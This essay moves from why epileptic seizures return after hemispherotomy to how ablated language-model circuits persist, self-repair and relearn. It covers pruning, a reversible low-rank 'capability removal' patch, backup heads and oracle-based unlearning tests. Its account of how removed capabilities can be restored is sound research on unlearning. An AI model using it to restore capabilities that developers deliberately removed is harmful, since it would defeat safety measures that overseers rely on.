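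The improvement in all eight patients is hard to explain unless the fibres had been carrying the seizures. But these were favourable cases, in which EEG pointed to the operated side and the scan showed a target for surgery. Results were more mixed in *Risk factors and results of hemispherotomy reoperations in children* (2020), which covers 14 children who had second operations at one centre. Scans had shown an incomplete disconnection in 11 of them. After a mean of four years, six of the 14 had no seizures, one had rare seizures, five were in class III and two were in class IV. Half of the children had malformations of the cortex, which were associated with a higher risk of relapse in the study. The malformations don't explain why these children did worse than Kiehna and colleagues' patients, because seven of those eight had them too.

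### When seizures come back

Some relapses come within days of surgery and others after years, so the reported rate depends on how long doctors follow their patients. *'To improve is to change'—but is it safe?* describes one surgeon's switch from lateral to vertical operations in 2022. At one year, 30 of 34 patients (88 percent) were in Engel class I, meaning they were free of disabling seizures, compared with 28 of 36 (78 percent) at the last follow-up.

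The fall was entirely in the lateral group:

| Engel class I | One year after surgery | Last follow-up | Mean follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral | 20 of 22 (91%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 3.6 years |
| Vertical | 10 of 12 (83%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 1.5 years |

The patients who had vertical operations have had less time to relapse, so these figures do not show that vertical surgery lasts better. Visible residual connections do not account for most of the failures either. Eight patients were outside class I at the last follow-up, but MRI showed residual connections in only two of the 35 patients scanned, both after lateral surgery. Two patients in the lateral group had a second hemispherotomy. One had relapsed after three years and had surviving fibres under the frontal lobe and behind the insula. The other relapsed after 12 months and had no obvious connection on the scan.

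Seizure freedom changed differently over time in other groups of patients. *Hemispherectomy in Adults and Adolescents* reports that 84 percent of 47 patients were free of seizures at six months and 76 percent at two years, with no further fall by five years. In a study of 30 patients with Rasmussen encephalitis, cited in *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen’s encephalitis*, the decline lasted longer, from 82 percent at one year to 64 percent at five and 56 percent at ten. In the group that Kiehna and colleagues studied, patients who relapsed had been free of seizures for an average of 32.5 months, with a range of 6 to 77.

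If the surviving fibres were there from the start, it is not obvious why seizures would stop for six years. Drugs may have suppressed seizures that a residual connection would otherwise let through. Cui and colleagues kept all their patients on one or two drugs after surgery and reduced the medication only after at least a year without seizures. The surviving fibres may also have matured. The patients in the DTI study had their first operation at a median age of under ten months, and fibres in the corpus callosum go on gaining myelin, the insulation that speeds up their impulses, for years after that. Finally, repeated discharges may strengthen the synapses at the far end of a surviving bundle, as they seem to do in rats. All three explanations are plausible, but none of these studies tested them.

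### Seizures from the other hemisphere or the insula

A patient can also relapse after a complete disconnection if seizures start in the hemisphere the surgeon left alone. Ramantani, Bulteau and colleagues (2023) analysed 457 children in *Not surgical technique, but etiology, contralateral MRI, prior surgery, and side of surgery*. The odds of recurrence were 5.5 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 11.1) when MRI showed abnormalities in the other hemisphere.

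In the Bielefeld study of 140 children, the link was even stronger among those with a complete disconnection. Their odds of relapse were 22 times as high if the other hemisphere had a lesion that could plausibly cause seizures. Only ten of these 89 children were not seizure-free at two years, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the direction makes sense, because once the surgeon has cut every connection out of the diseased hemisphere, any remaining seizures must start somewhere else.

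Bingaman and Wyllie, of the Cleveland Clinic, are less worried by such findings. *When Seizures Recur After Hemispherectomy* reports that 75 percent of hemispherectomy patients have some milder abnormality in the other hemisphere, and that it does not significantly affect the outcome. The two views may be compatible, because faint scarring is much more common than a lesion likely to cause seizures.

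Epileptic cortex in the insula is the other main suspected cause. Some surgeons leave the insula in place because of the arteries on its surface. Kim and colleagues tested 19 patients to see whether the insula could still produce seizures. After completing the rest of the operation, they laid strips of electrodes on the exposed insula and recorded for three to six minutes on each side. They saw seizures in five patients and removed the insula in all five. MRI had shown nothing abnormal there in three of them. Four of the five had malformations or an overgrown hemisphere, and the fifth had Rasmussen encephalitis. None of the six patients with strokes around birth had insular seizures.

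Four of these five patients became seizure-free, as did 12 of the 14 whose insula had shown no seizure activity. This doesn't prove that removing the insula helped, because the team never left an insula in place after recording a seizure from it. The wide gap in the Bielefeld study is stronger evidence that the insula matters.

An insula left connected after surgery differs little from any other residual connection, although surgeons often list it as a separate explanation for relapse. If the surgeon has not cut beneath the insula, it is still attached to the basal ganglia and the rest of the brain, so a seizure that starts there can spread even if every fibre from the isolated cortex was cut. Kalbhenn and colleagues count a connected insula as an incomplete disconnection.

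To find the source of new seizures, doctors compare them with those from before surgery, since similar seizures suggest the same source. They also record seizures on video-EEG to see which side becomes active first, and use MRI with DTI to look for surviving fibres. Positron emission tomography (PET), which shows how much sugar each region consumes, can reveal unusually active tissue on the disconnected side or problems on the other. Doctors also consider the original disease, because Rasmussen encephalitis rarely affects both hemispheres, while other conditions do so more often.

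### The limits of EEG and MRI

Scalp EEG can make a seizure appear to start in the wrong hemisphere. The electrodes detect activity only when a fairly large area of cortex fires together, and a shrunken, partly removed hemisphere may produce seizures too small to register. The electrodes then detect the seizure only after it has spread to the healthy hemisphere, which has enough intact cortex to amplify it.

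Natteru and colleagues use this to explain the misleading EEG of the girl whose disconnected right hemisphere was later removed. Between seizures, 60 to 65 percent of her epileptic discharges came from the healthy left hemisphere. Magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain cells produce, also placed the source of her seizures there. Her DTI scan showed no residual connection. Together, these results would usually mean that she had a new epilepsy in her only working hemisphere and that more surgery on the right would be pointless.

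Her doctors doubted this reading because her left hemisphere looked normal on scans and Rasmussen encephalitis is rarely bilateral. After they removed the right hemisphere, her seizures stopped and the discharges on the left disappeared. An independent source on the left should have survived the surgery, so the disappearance of these discharges suggests they depended on the right hemisphere. Her doctors began to withdraw her drugs a year after the operation.

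Bingaman and Wyllie describe a similar case in a ten-month-old girl who had had a stroke around birth. Her staring spells returned four days after surgeons disconnected her right hemisphere. EEG showed seizures that were stronger on the left, and no connection was visible on MRI. Surgeons then removed the right hemisphere, and six months later she was free of seizures and her left hemisphere produced normal rhythms. Both patients were treated at the same hospital, which favours this approach, and successes are more likely than failures to appear as case reports. The two cases therefore show that the tests can mislead, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

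EEG can mislead in the opposite direction too, since the isolated hemisphere often produces epileptic discharges in children whose surgery has worked.

A clear MRI doesn't prove complete disconnection either. DTI averages water movement over small blocks of tissue, typically about two millimetres across, so it can miss a thin bundle among fibres that run in other directions. Surgery also distorts the anatomy so much that, according to Baltus and colleagues, even highly specialised radiologists sometimes struggle to interpret the images. Bingaman and Wyllie suspect that MRI misses small nests of epileptic cells that are still connected.

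Seizures can also continue or return when scans show no surviving connection. Del Gaudio and colleagues treated a patient with Rasmussen encephalitis who relapsed with continuous seizures after ten months. MRI suggested that a callosal connection had survived, so the surgeons completed the cut. Later scans confirmed a full disconnection, but the seizures did not improve. Another of their patients, whose epilepsy followed a severe head injury, relapsed after two years although MRI showed no remaining connection.

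Functional MRI might offer a further check because it measures whether activity in the two hemispheres rises and falls together. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, the correlation between hemispheres was 0.09 in one patient and 0.03 in another, compared with medians of 0.50 and 0.75 in their control groups. But one patient's isolated cortex still appeared linked to the cerebellum on the same side, although the operation should have cut that link. Two patients are too few to show whether this test would detect a residual connection too thin for DTI.

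Scanning during the operation at least lets the surgeon cut missed connections that show on the scan. Baltus and colleagues cite a series of 32 patients who had MRI with DTI before the surgeon closed the skull. The scans suggested an incomplete disconnection in 11, and the surgeons cut further straight away.

### Results of a second operation

Surgeons can cut the residual connection or remove the hemisphere. Removal does not require them to know where the connection is, but it carries a higher risk of hydrocephalus. Published results vary widely:

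| Patients | Second operation | Seizure-free afterwards | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 with fibres visible on DTI | Cutting those fibres | 5 (63%) | Kiehna and colleagues |
| 4 with connections visible on MRI | Endoscopic surgery to complete the cut | 4 (100%) | Baltus and colleagues, citing another series |
| 14 children, 11 with a visibly incomplete disconnection | Further hemispheric surgery | 6 (43%) | *Risk factors and results of hemispherotomy reoperations in children* |
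| 10 with Rasmussen encephalitis | Further hemispheric surgery | 5 (50%) | Baltus and colleagues, citing another series |
| 5 with Rasmussen encephalitis | Further hemispheric surgery | 5 (100%) | Natteru and colleagues, citing another series |
| 36 at the Cleveland Clinic | Conversion to anatomical hemispherectomy | 19% | Baltus and colleagues, citing the clinic's series |

The 36 Cleveland patients did better than the last row suggests. Another 45 percent of them had fewer seizures, and Cleveland Clinic's *The role of reoperation in postoperative seizure recurrence* reports that two thirds were seizure-free or improved by more than 90 percent. Children with malformations did poorly. In a separate group of 26 children at the same clinic who had already had some form of disconnection, a third became seizure-free after further surgery, usually removal.

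Bingaman and Wyllie estimate from their own experience that about half of patients become seizure-free after a disconnection is converted to a removal, and that another quarter improve worthwhile amounts. Natteru and colleagues, who include Bingaman, cite a seizure-freedom rate of 20 to 33 percent for second operations in general. The lower range is safer to give a family because it comes from published series.

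Removal probably appears less successful than a targeted cut because surgeons use it in harder cases, including patients with no visible surviving connection. Even so, surviving connections can explain only some of the remaining seizures. Removal should stop any seizure that starts in the hemisphere's cortex, whatever route the seizure takes. If half or more of patients still have seizures after removal, many of those seizures must come from the other hemisphere or from deep tissue that the surgeon left behind. Some patients may have had a second source from the start. In others, years of seizures spreading through a surviving connection may have created one.

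### Whether cut fibres grow back

A late relapse could in principle mean that cut fibres have regrown, but fibres in the adult brain and spinal cord rarely regrow over long distances the way severed nerves in the limbs can. The part of a fibre beyond the cut loses contact with its cell body and degenerates, and scar tissue and molecules from damaged myelin hinder new growth.

Scans after disconnection are mostly consistent with this explanation. *Tracking the Re-organization of Motor Functions After Disconnective Surgery* followed the corticospinal tract, the main pathway for voluntary movement, from the cortex to the spinal cord. In one patient, diffusion tensor imaging showed the tract on the diseased side before surgery but not afterwards. The researchers compared the two sides of the brainstem using an index that is close to zero when they match. This patient's index went from −0.23 before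 surgery to −0.60 at six months and −0.69 at three years. A second patient changed in the same way. In a third, the index moved back towards zero between the second and third years, from −0.77 to −0.60. That is a single shift in an indirect measure, and changes on the healthy side could also produce it.

None of this rules out regrowth in a baby. Young animals regrow cut fibres better than adults do, and many children have a hemispherotomy in their first year. To show regrowth clearly, researchers would need two scans of the same child, one soon after surgery with a bundle absent and one at the relapse with it present. Even then, the early scan might have missed a thin bundle that later thickened. Intact fibres can also sprout new branches near their ends, which would make a surviving connection more effective without any cut fibre growing back.

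When seizures do spread out of the isolated hemisphere, they are more likely to travel along fibres the surgeon never cut than along fibres that regrew. Residual connections cluster in the places that are hardest for the surgeon to reach, whereas regrown fibres could appear anywhere along the cut. The scans made during surgery are stronger evidence, because they suggested gaps in the disconnection in about a third of patients before any fibre had time to regrow.

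## What ablating a circuit cuts, and what takes over at once

A hemispherotomy always cuts physical fibres, but some methods of ablating a circuit leave all of the model's weights unchanged. The choice of method matters for retraining, because training doesn't have to rebuild whatever the ablation left in place. Other components can also make up for part of the lost function immediately, before any retraining.

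### Kinds of ablation

The mildest kind of ablation changes only activations, the numbers that components output while the model runs. The researcher intercepts the output of an attention head, say, and substitutes another value before the later layers read it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare three substitutes:

- zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros
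- mean ablation, which uses the head's average output over a batch of text
- resample ablation, which uses the output the same head gave on an unrelated text

None of these interventions changes the model's weights, so the model works normally again as soon as they stop. Researchers use activation ablation to find out what a component does. It can't show whether a capability would come back under retraining, because the capability never left the weights.

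In weight ablation, the researcher sets some of the model's weights to zero and saves the result, so anyone who later runs the saved model gets the ablated version. But the zeroed weights stay in the weight matrices, and further training can give them new values unless the trainer holds them at zero.

A researcher can also delete units from the architecture. Deleting a neuron shrinks both the matrix that held its input weights and the matrix that held its output weights. The smaller model produces exactly the same outputs as one in which all the neuron's weights are zero, but training cannot give new values to weights that no longer exist. Deleting units is the closest equivalent to removing a hemisphere. It works for whole neurons and attention heads, but not for individual weights scattered through a matrix, because a matrix needs an entry in every position.

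### What training can restore in a single neuron

The simplest case is one MLP neuron with the output

y = v · s(w·x)

Here x is the input, w holds the input weights, which determine the pattern the neuron responds to, and v is the output weight, which determines what the neuron does to the rest of the network. The activation function s bends the result. A common choice is GELU, a smooth curve with s(0) = 0 and a slope of one half at zero. Let g stand for the rate at which the loss changes with y. The gradients that drive training are then

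∂L/∂v = g · s(w·x)

∂L/∂w = g · v · s′(w·x) · x

Each gradient depends on the weight at the other end of the neuron, so the effect of an ablation depends on which end the researcher sets to zero:

| Weights at zero | Gradient on v | Gradient on w | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| v only | Nonzero when the neuron is active | Zero at first | Reconnects the old feature |
| w only | Zero at first | Nonzero | Has to learn a feature again |
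| Both, with no bias | Zero | Zero | None; the neuron stays dead |

Zeroing only v resembles a hemispherotomy. The neuron still detects its pattern, but the result no longer reaches the rest of the network. Training has to recover only one number, which it can do quickly. Suppose that w·x is 2, that v was 3 before the ablation, and that the loss is half the squared error. With w held fixed and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent brings v from 0 back to 2.98 in ten steps.

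Zeroing only w destroys the pattern itself. The output weight v still determines the neuron's effect when it is active, and the gradient on w is nonzero, so the neuron can learn. But the first update moves w according to the new training examples, and w no longer holds any information about the old pattern that would direct the update back toward it.

When both are zero, both gradients are zero too. Gradient descent then leaves the neuron at exactly zero however long it runs, and so does weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights a little at every step. A tiny random change to the weights would be enough to let training change the neuron again.

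Whether the neuron can recover also depends on its bias and activation function. Many neurons have a bias b, a constant added to w·x. If the researcher zeroes w and v but leaves a nonzero b, the neuron outputs s(b) on every input before v is applied. The gradient on v is then nonzero, so v starts to change, and w soon follows. With the activation function ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input, software normally treats the slope at exactly zero as zero. A ReLU neuron therefore stays disabled if only w and b are zero, even with v intact.

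Most recent models use gated neurons, including all four that Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, analyse, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, p and q, and computes

y = v · s(p·x) · (q·x)

Here the gradient on each set of weights contains a factor from each of the other two. If any two of the three sets are zero, all three gradients are zero and the neuron is dead.

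LoRA can revive a neuron that ordinary fine-tuning cannot. In its usual setup, matrix A starts with random values and B with zeros. Training soon makes B nonzero through the layer's live neurons, and since A mixes all the neurons, the product BA gives the dead neuron an output weight as well. If LoRA also covers the input weights, a GELU neuron can then start to learn. A gated neuron with all its weights at zero stays dead because the two values it multiplies are both still zero.

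The capability may return even if the ablated neuron stays dead. One layer of Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, has 11,008 neurons. If the ablation made the model's answers worse, the loss on those answers is now higher, and that error produces gradients in all the neurons that are still alive. Any of them can learn the missing computation. The derivation shows only that the capability cannot return through the dead neuron. How much training the rest of the network needs to recover it has to be measured experimentally.

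### Selective pruning and low-rank patches

Selective pruning deletes neurons in just this thorough way. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, score each neuron by

average activity on the forget set ÷ (average activity on the retain set + ε)

where they ignore the sign of the activity and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They then zero the input weights, output weights and input bias of the highest-scoring neurons. By the argument above, ordinary fine-tuning can't bring these neurons back.

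Their main test was to remove programming ability while preserving general text prediction. They pruned 2 percent of the MLP neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each round, partly because a backup often takes over when part of a model is removed. In OPT-6.7B, the largest of Meta's OPT models that they pruned, reducing accuracy on code by about 80 percent also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20 percent. Milder pruning reduced accuracy on code by about 35 percent and on general text by 5 percent. Programming and general prediction evidently share many neurons.

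How well pruning separates coding ability from general text ability depends on the model. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned MLP neurons in OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the drop in performance on code and the drop on general text was 59.6 percentage points, compared with 28.4 when they pruned neurons inside attention heads. In Pythia-1.4B, both gaps were about 46 points. They suspect the difference between the models comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons, which OPT's developers used and Pythia's did not.

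Pochinkov and Schoots also expect pruning to remove an unwanted behaviour more fundamentally than methods that train the model to hide it. They didn't test this. They name the obvious measure, how much retraining restores the original performance, but say they left it out because retraining large models is expensive.

Low-rank capability ablation adds a patch to the model instead of deleting part of it. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) train a rank-2 LoRA patch BA on top of the original weights W. The training objective narrows the gap between the probabilities the model gives to a right answer and a wrong one, so that it no longer favours the right one. A penalty keeps the patch's output small on ordinary text.

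On Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, the patch lowered accuracy by 20 to 43 percentage points on five tasks, including translation and moral reasoning. Perplexity on general text rose only from 11.1 to at most 11.2. For comparison, the team used standard methods to locate important components and added noise to them. On one task, doing this to the components found by causal tracing lowered accuracy by 38 points, but it also raised perplexity to 104, which means the model had more or less stopped working.

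The patch is precise, but in principle it is easy to reverse. Anyone who has it as a separate file can leave it out and get the original model back exactly. If the developer merges it into the weights and publishes only W + BA, an outsider can't simply subtract it. But the change to each matrix still has a rank of only 2, so another rank-2 patch, −BA, would cancel it. The main experiments don't test how easily fine-tuning would find such a patch.

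### Deleting a region for coding

Researchers can also ablate individual weights instead of whole neurons. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that matter for writing code but not for language in general. To roughly estimate how much the loss would change if a weight became zero, they multiplied the weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. For each of ten programming languages, they summed a weight's estimates over text in that language and took the absolute value, then added the ten values together. They did the same for Wikipedia articles in six human languages.

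The coding region consists of the weights in the top k percent for code, minus any that are also in the top k percent for Wikipedia. With k at 0.5 percent, the region in Llama-3.1-8B has about 24 million weights, or roughly 0.3 percent of the model.

Deleting 24 million weights might damage any model, so the team also ablated a matched control, which was a different set of weights of the same size. It took the same number from each matrix and had a similar spread of large and small values. They then tested each model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, on GSM8K, which contains school-level maths problems in words, and on HellaSwag, which tests common sense:

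| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| Coding region at zero | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| Matched control at zero | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |

The control makes this strong evidence that these weights matter for coding. The team had also left Python out of the text they used to find the region, so the weights evidently serve programming more broadly. But the region isn't specific to coding, since the model also lost over three quarters of its mathematics score and its perplexity nearly doubled. After a smaller cut, with k at 0.25 percent, the model scored 3.7 on HumanEval and 47.5 on GSM8K.

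In the other two models tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same procedure also reduced HumanEval scores to zero but harmed mathematics less. Mistral-7B's GSM8K score fell from 54 to 32, and the control alone lowered it to 39.

A model that scores zero on HumanEval may also still have some of its knowledge of programming. A program with one syntax error fails the test, so damage to the last step of writing code could produce the same zero as damage to the knowledge behind it.

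Kum and colleagues did not retrain any model after ablating it, so their result cannot show whether the deletion lasts. The one-neuron case gives some reason to doubt that it does. The gradient on a weight depends on its input and on the error that reaches its neuron, but not on the weight's own value. If the deleted weights were spread evenly, each MLP neuron would lose only about 40 of its roughly 12,000 weights. Nearly all neurons would still work, so training could change the zeroed weights straight away.

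### Regions and circuits that move

Kum and colleagues tested whether the region still matters after a model is modified. They took the region found in one version of a model and ablated it in another version, which they had compressed to lower precision, pruned by removing 30 percent of its weights, or fine-tuned with LoRA. In almost all of the 21 pairs, the HumanEval score fell to zero or close to it. But they modified the models before ablating them, and a test of relearning needs the opposite order.

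When the search for the region was repeated on the modified models, the region was partly in other places. The new region contained between 22 and 73 percent of the old one, with a median of about 60 percent. Repeating the search on an unchanged model with different text samples recovered at least 92 percent, so random variation in the samples doesn't explain the shift. The weights in both regions usually mattered most, but ablating them alone reduced the HumanEval score to exactly zero in only four of the 21 pairs, which suggests that the rest of the region contributes too.

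Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed the movement of circuits during training itself. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and judging whether a film review is positive, and extracted the circuit for each task again and again along the way. To measure how far a circuit had moved, they added up the changes in the causal effect of every connection:

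circuit distance = Σ |effect after training − effect before|

Circuits changed considerably, even for a task on which the model was already more than 85 percent accurate. Connections involving attention heads changed much more than those involving MLP layers. The team links this to a common view that attention heads hold skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern, while MLP layers hold facts.

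They then tested whether knowing the circuit in advance helps. They trained either only the 800 components that made up the arithmetic circuit before training or 800 components chosen at random. Both worked better than training every component, but training the circuit was not substantially better than training the random set. Accuracy improved when they instead used the circuit that had formed by the end of an earlier training run.

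Locating the circuit in advance helped slightly more with removing facts. In an unlearning test on biological knowledge, updating the located circuit produced an error rate of 73.6 percent on the forget set, versus 71.6 percent for random components and 68.5 percent for the whole model. For a pattern-copying skill, the results for the located circuit and random components were nearly equal, at 95.5 and 95.2 percent.

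The two studies measure different things, though their findings may look contradictory. Kum and colleagues found that an old region remains a good target, but they fine-tuned on only 500 general examples, which was unlikely to move the coding ability. Chen and colleagues found that an old circuit is a poor guide after training for ten passes on the tasks whose circuits they were following. Both found that training changes which weights a search picks out.

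Neither team started with an ablated model. But if circuits move this freely in intact models, a capability that returns under retraining may return in a different place. Holding the ablated weights at zero would then not be enough to stop the capability from returning.

### How a cut changes the parts it spares

An ablation can also change the behavior of components it leaves untouched, because their inputs change. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) showed this in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. The paper used a task called indirect object identification, in which the model has to supply the last word of a sentence about two people. If Mary and John go shopping together and John hands someone a drink, for example, the missing name should be "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues had traced this ability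 to a circuit of 26 attention heads, in which a few "name movers" copy the right name to the end.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka zeroed 30 percent of the model's MLP neurons and left all 26 heads in place. Accuracy fell from 94.8 to 17.7 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two names. The name movers still copied names, but mostly the wrong one. One of them gave 65 percent of its attention to the wrong name, John, and 5 percent to Mary.

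The explanation for this reversal is uncertain. The two researchers attribute it to the loss of the neurons with the largest weights, but they describe removing those with the smallest. The measurement is clear enough, though, and it means that a circuit can survive an ablation intact and still stop performing its function.

When Faumi and Sumanathilaka instead zeroed half of the attention heads, starting with those with the smallest weights, the zeroed heads included the name movers, and accuracy fell to 45.7 percent. A model that picks the wrong name five times out of six still distinguishes the two names, so a low score alone is poor evidence that the model has lost the ability.

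### Self-repair

The remaining parts can also compensate for the loss as soon as the circuit is ablated, without further training or any change to the weights. This is called self-repair, and the name movers in GPT-2 small are the standard example. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the model's preference for the right name as the difference between two logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Ablating the three main name movers reduced this difference only from 2.57 to 2.29.

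Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues had called backup name movers, compensated by roughly tripling their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. In another test, the team ablated the main heads but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the change in the backups was supporting the answer.

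In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation when they ablated whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Unlike the monster's new heads, the compensating layers existed before the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda then looked for self-repair in ordinary text and for single heads. They defined a head's direct effect as the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving aside any influence through later components. Self-repair is the gap between the loss one would expect from this and the loss that actually occurs:

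self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair amounts to 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly in the later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that they doubted any single mechanism could explain it. For some tokens, the model did better without the head.

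Part of the effect comes from normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the size before ablation and S′ the size after, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

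Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and the stream shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. The effect also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head they examined closely, zero ablation shrank the stream on every token they tested, and resample ablation did so on 91 percent. They therefore advise against zero ablation.

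Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a head adds x to the correct logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, their net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the other 0.7x counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons accounted for much of it on any one prompt, but those neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

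### Finding the backups before they are needed

Backups make it harder to delete a capability in practice. Surgeons know where residual connections are most likely to survive, but a backup head can be left intact because nobody identified it as a target. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement of the intact model, so more measurements of that kind would not help find it.

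Their method compares two ablations for each candidate. They ablate the candidate in the intact model and measure how much the output changes, then do the same in a model that has already lost the main circuit. The score is the difference:

score = effect with the main circuit gone − effect with the main circuit present

Backup heads score highly because their effect grows after the ablation. Irrelevant heads do not score highly because they have little effect before or after it, and neither do heads that are always important, because their effect stays similar.

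On the name-mover circuit, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model scored 67 percent, and guessing would give 50. When the team instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, so the method responds to which circuit is missing and not just to the amount of damage. With normalisation held fixed, the figure rose to 98 percent, which rules out normalisation as the source of these backups.

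The method works less well elsewhere. Across four kinds of circuit, its scores agreed with a direct measurement of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In tests on eight other models, the heads selected with it to complete a circuit did better than randomly chosen heads in all eight, but better than a simple choice of similar heads in only five. The researcher must also already know the main circuit, so the method can only extend an existing list of targets.

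### Is self-repair an artefact of ablation?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair comes from the way researchers ablate. They asked four models whether factual statements were true, using pairs that differed only in the fact, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of its verdict. They then set these neurons to a range of values and expressed each value as a "dose":

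λ = (value − midpoint) ÷ half the gap

The midpoint and the gap refer to the neuron's activations on the true and false versions of the statement. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value for the statement, a dose of 0 removes the information about truth, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite answer. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the false version. An activation of 2 is then a dose of 0. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which is a dose of −2. This pushes the model towards "false" twice as hard as the false statement would, rather than only removing the signal for "true".

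The standard methods therefore give a different dose for each pair of statements, and the researcher doesn't choose that dose. This may be one reason earlier measurements of self-repair were so noisy.

The team next measured how other parts of the model responded. For most of them, the contribution E to the verdict followed a straight line:

E(λ) = baseline + γλ

Of 81 downstream neurons and similar units, 68 had a slope γ that differed reliably from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so they contributed more to the right verdict as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units counterweights. The researchers fitted the lines to responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and the lines predicted the responses at the half doses with a typical error of 9 percent of each unit's range.

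A backup that switched on only after a failure should stay flat at first and then rise. A straight line suggests that the counterweight was already opposing the main signal before ablation, and that ablation merely released it. This extends the idea of anti-erasure to a much wider set of components. In GPT-2 small, the test could be applied to ten heads in the name-mover circuit. Seven of them followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

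The evidence for this argument is narrow. The team tested the four larger models on a single task, read the answer from a single token, and chose the 81 units because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked, far less than the 30 percent Rushing and Nanda found. Both figures may be right, since swapping a neuron's value for its opposite does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as deleting a head does.

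The critique changes the explanation of self-repair more than the facts. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew step by step as they removed more of the main heads, which fits a negative slope as well as dormant backups becoming active. On either account, GPT-2 small still names the right person after losing its three main name movers, using weights it already had.

These backups could speed up retraining, because heads that already supply part of the answer should need less adjustment than heads that have never done the task. This is still a guess, since Gong and colleagues kept every weight frozen.

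## Relearning and how it is measured

A network can learn a capability from scratch, so the return of an ablated one proves little unless researchers compare the training it took with the training a model that never had the capability would have needed.

### Relearning cost

The standard of comparison is an oracle model. Researchers train it in the same way as the original but leave out all data on the capability in question. They then fine-tune the ablated model and the oracle on the same examples and count how many each needs to reach a chosen score:

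relearning cost = examples the ablated model needs ÷ examples the oracle needs

A value near 0 means the ablated model had a large head start, so much of the capability must have survived. A value near 1 means it had to learn roughly as much as a model trained from scratch.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 80 percent of a set of anagrams. Researchers ablate it in two different ways and count the examples each version needs to get back to 70 percent:

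| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Examples needed to reach 70% | Relearning cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated version A | 4% | 300 | 0.03 |
| Ablated version B | 4% | 9,000 | 0.90 |
| Oracle | 4% | 10,000 | 1 |

A test straight after the ablation doesn't distinguish A from B, but A kept most of what it needs to solve anagrams and B kept very little. The number of examples the oracle needs matters just as much for interpreting the results. If any model that can spell learns anagrams easily, the oracle might need only 400 examples. Version A would then have a relearning cost of 0.75, and its fast recovery would be weak evidence that anything had survived the ablation.

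The result also depends on the target score and the training settings. A model that kept half of a skill might reach 50 percent quickly and then improve as slowly as the oracle. If the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is too small, every model seems to have lost the capability permanently. Researchers therefore try several learning rates and use the fastest recovery.

If version C needed 15,000 examples, its relearning ratio would be above 1, most likely because the ablation had also damaged abilities that C needs for learning, such as reading the question. One way to check would be to ablate the same number of randomly chosen weights in the oracle and see how much this slows its learning.

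### Matching an oracle's outputs

An oracle requires a full training run on filtered data, which is usually too expensive for a large model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used small models to test whether a model that behaves like an oracle also relearns like one. They trained a model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. Their oracle had the same design but was trained on only the English half. They repeated the experiment with arithmetic, where the original model learned all four operations and the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

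The team then trained the original model to imitate the oracle, both on the material it should keep and on the material it should lose. The training minimised the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

KL = Σ p × log(p/q)

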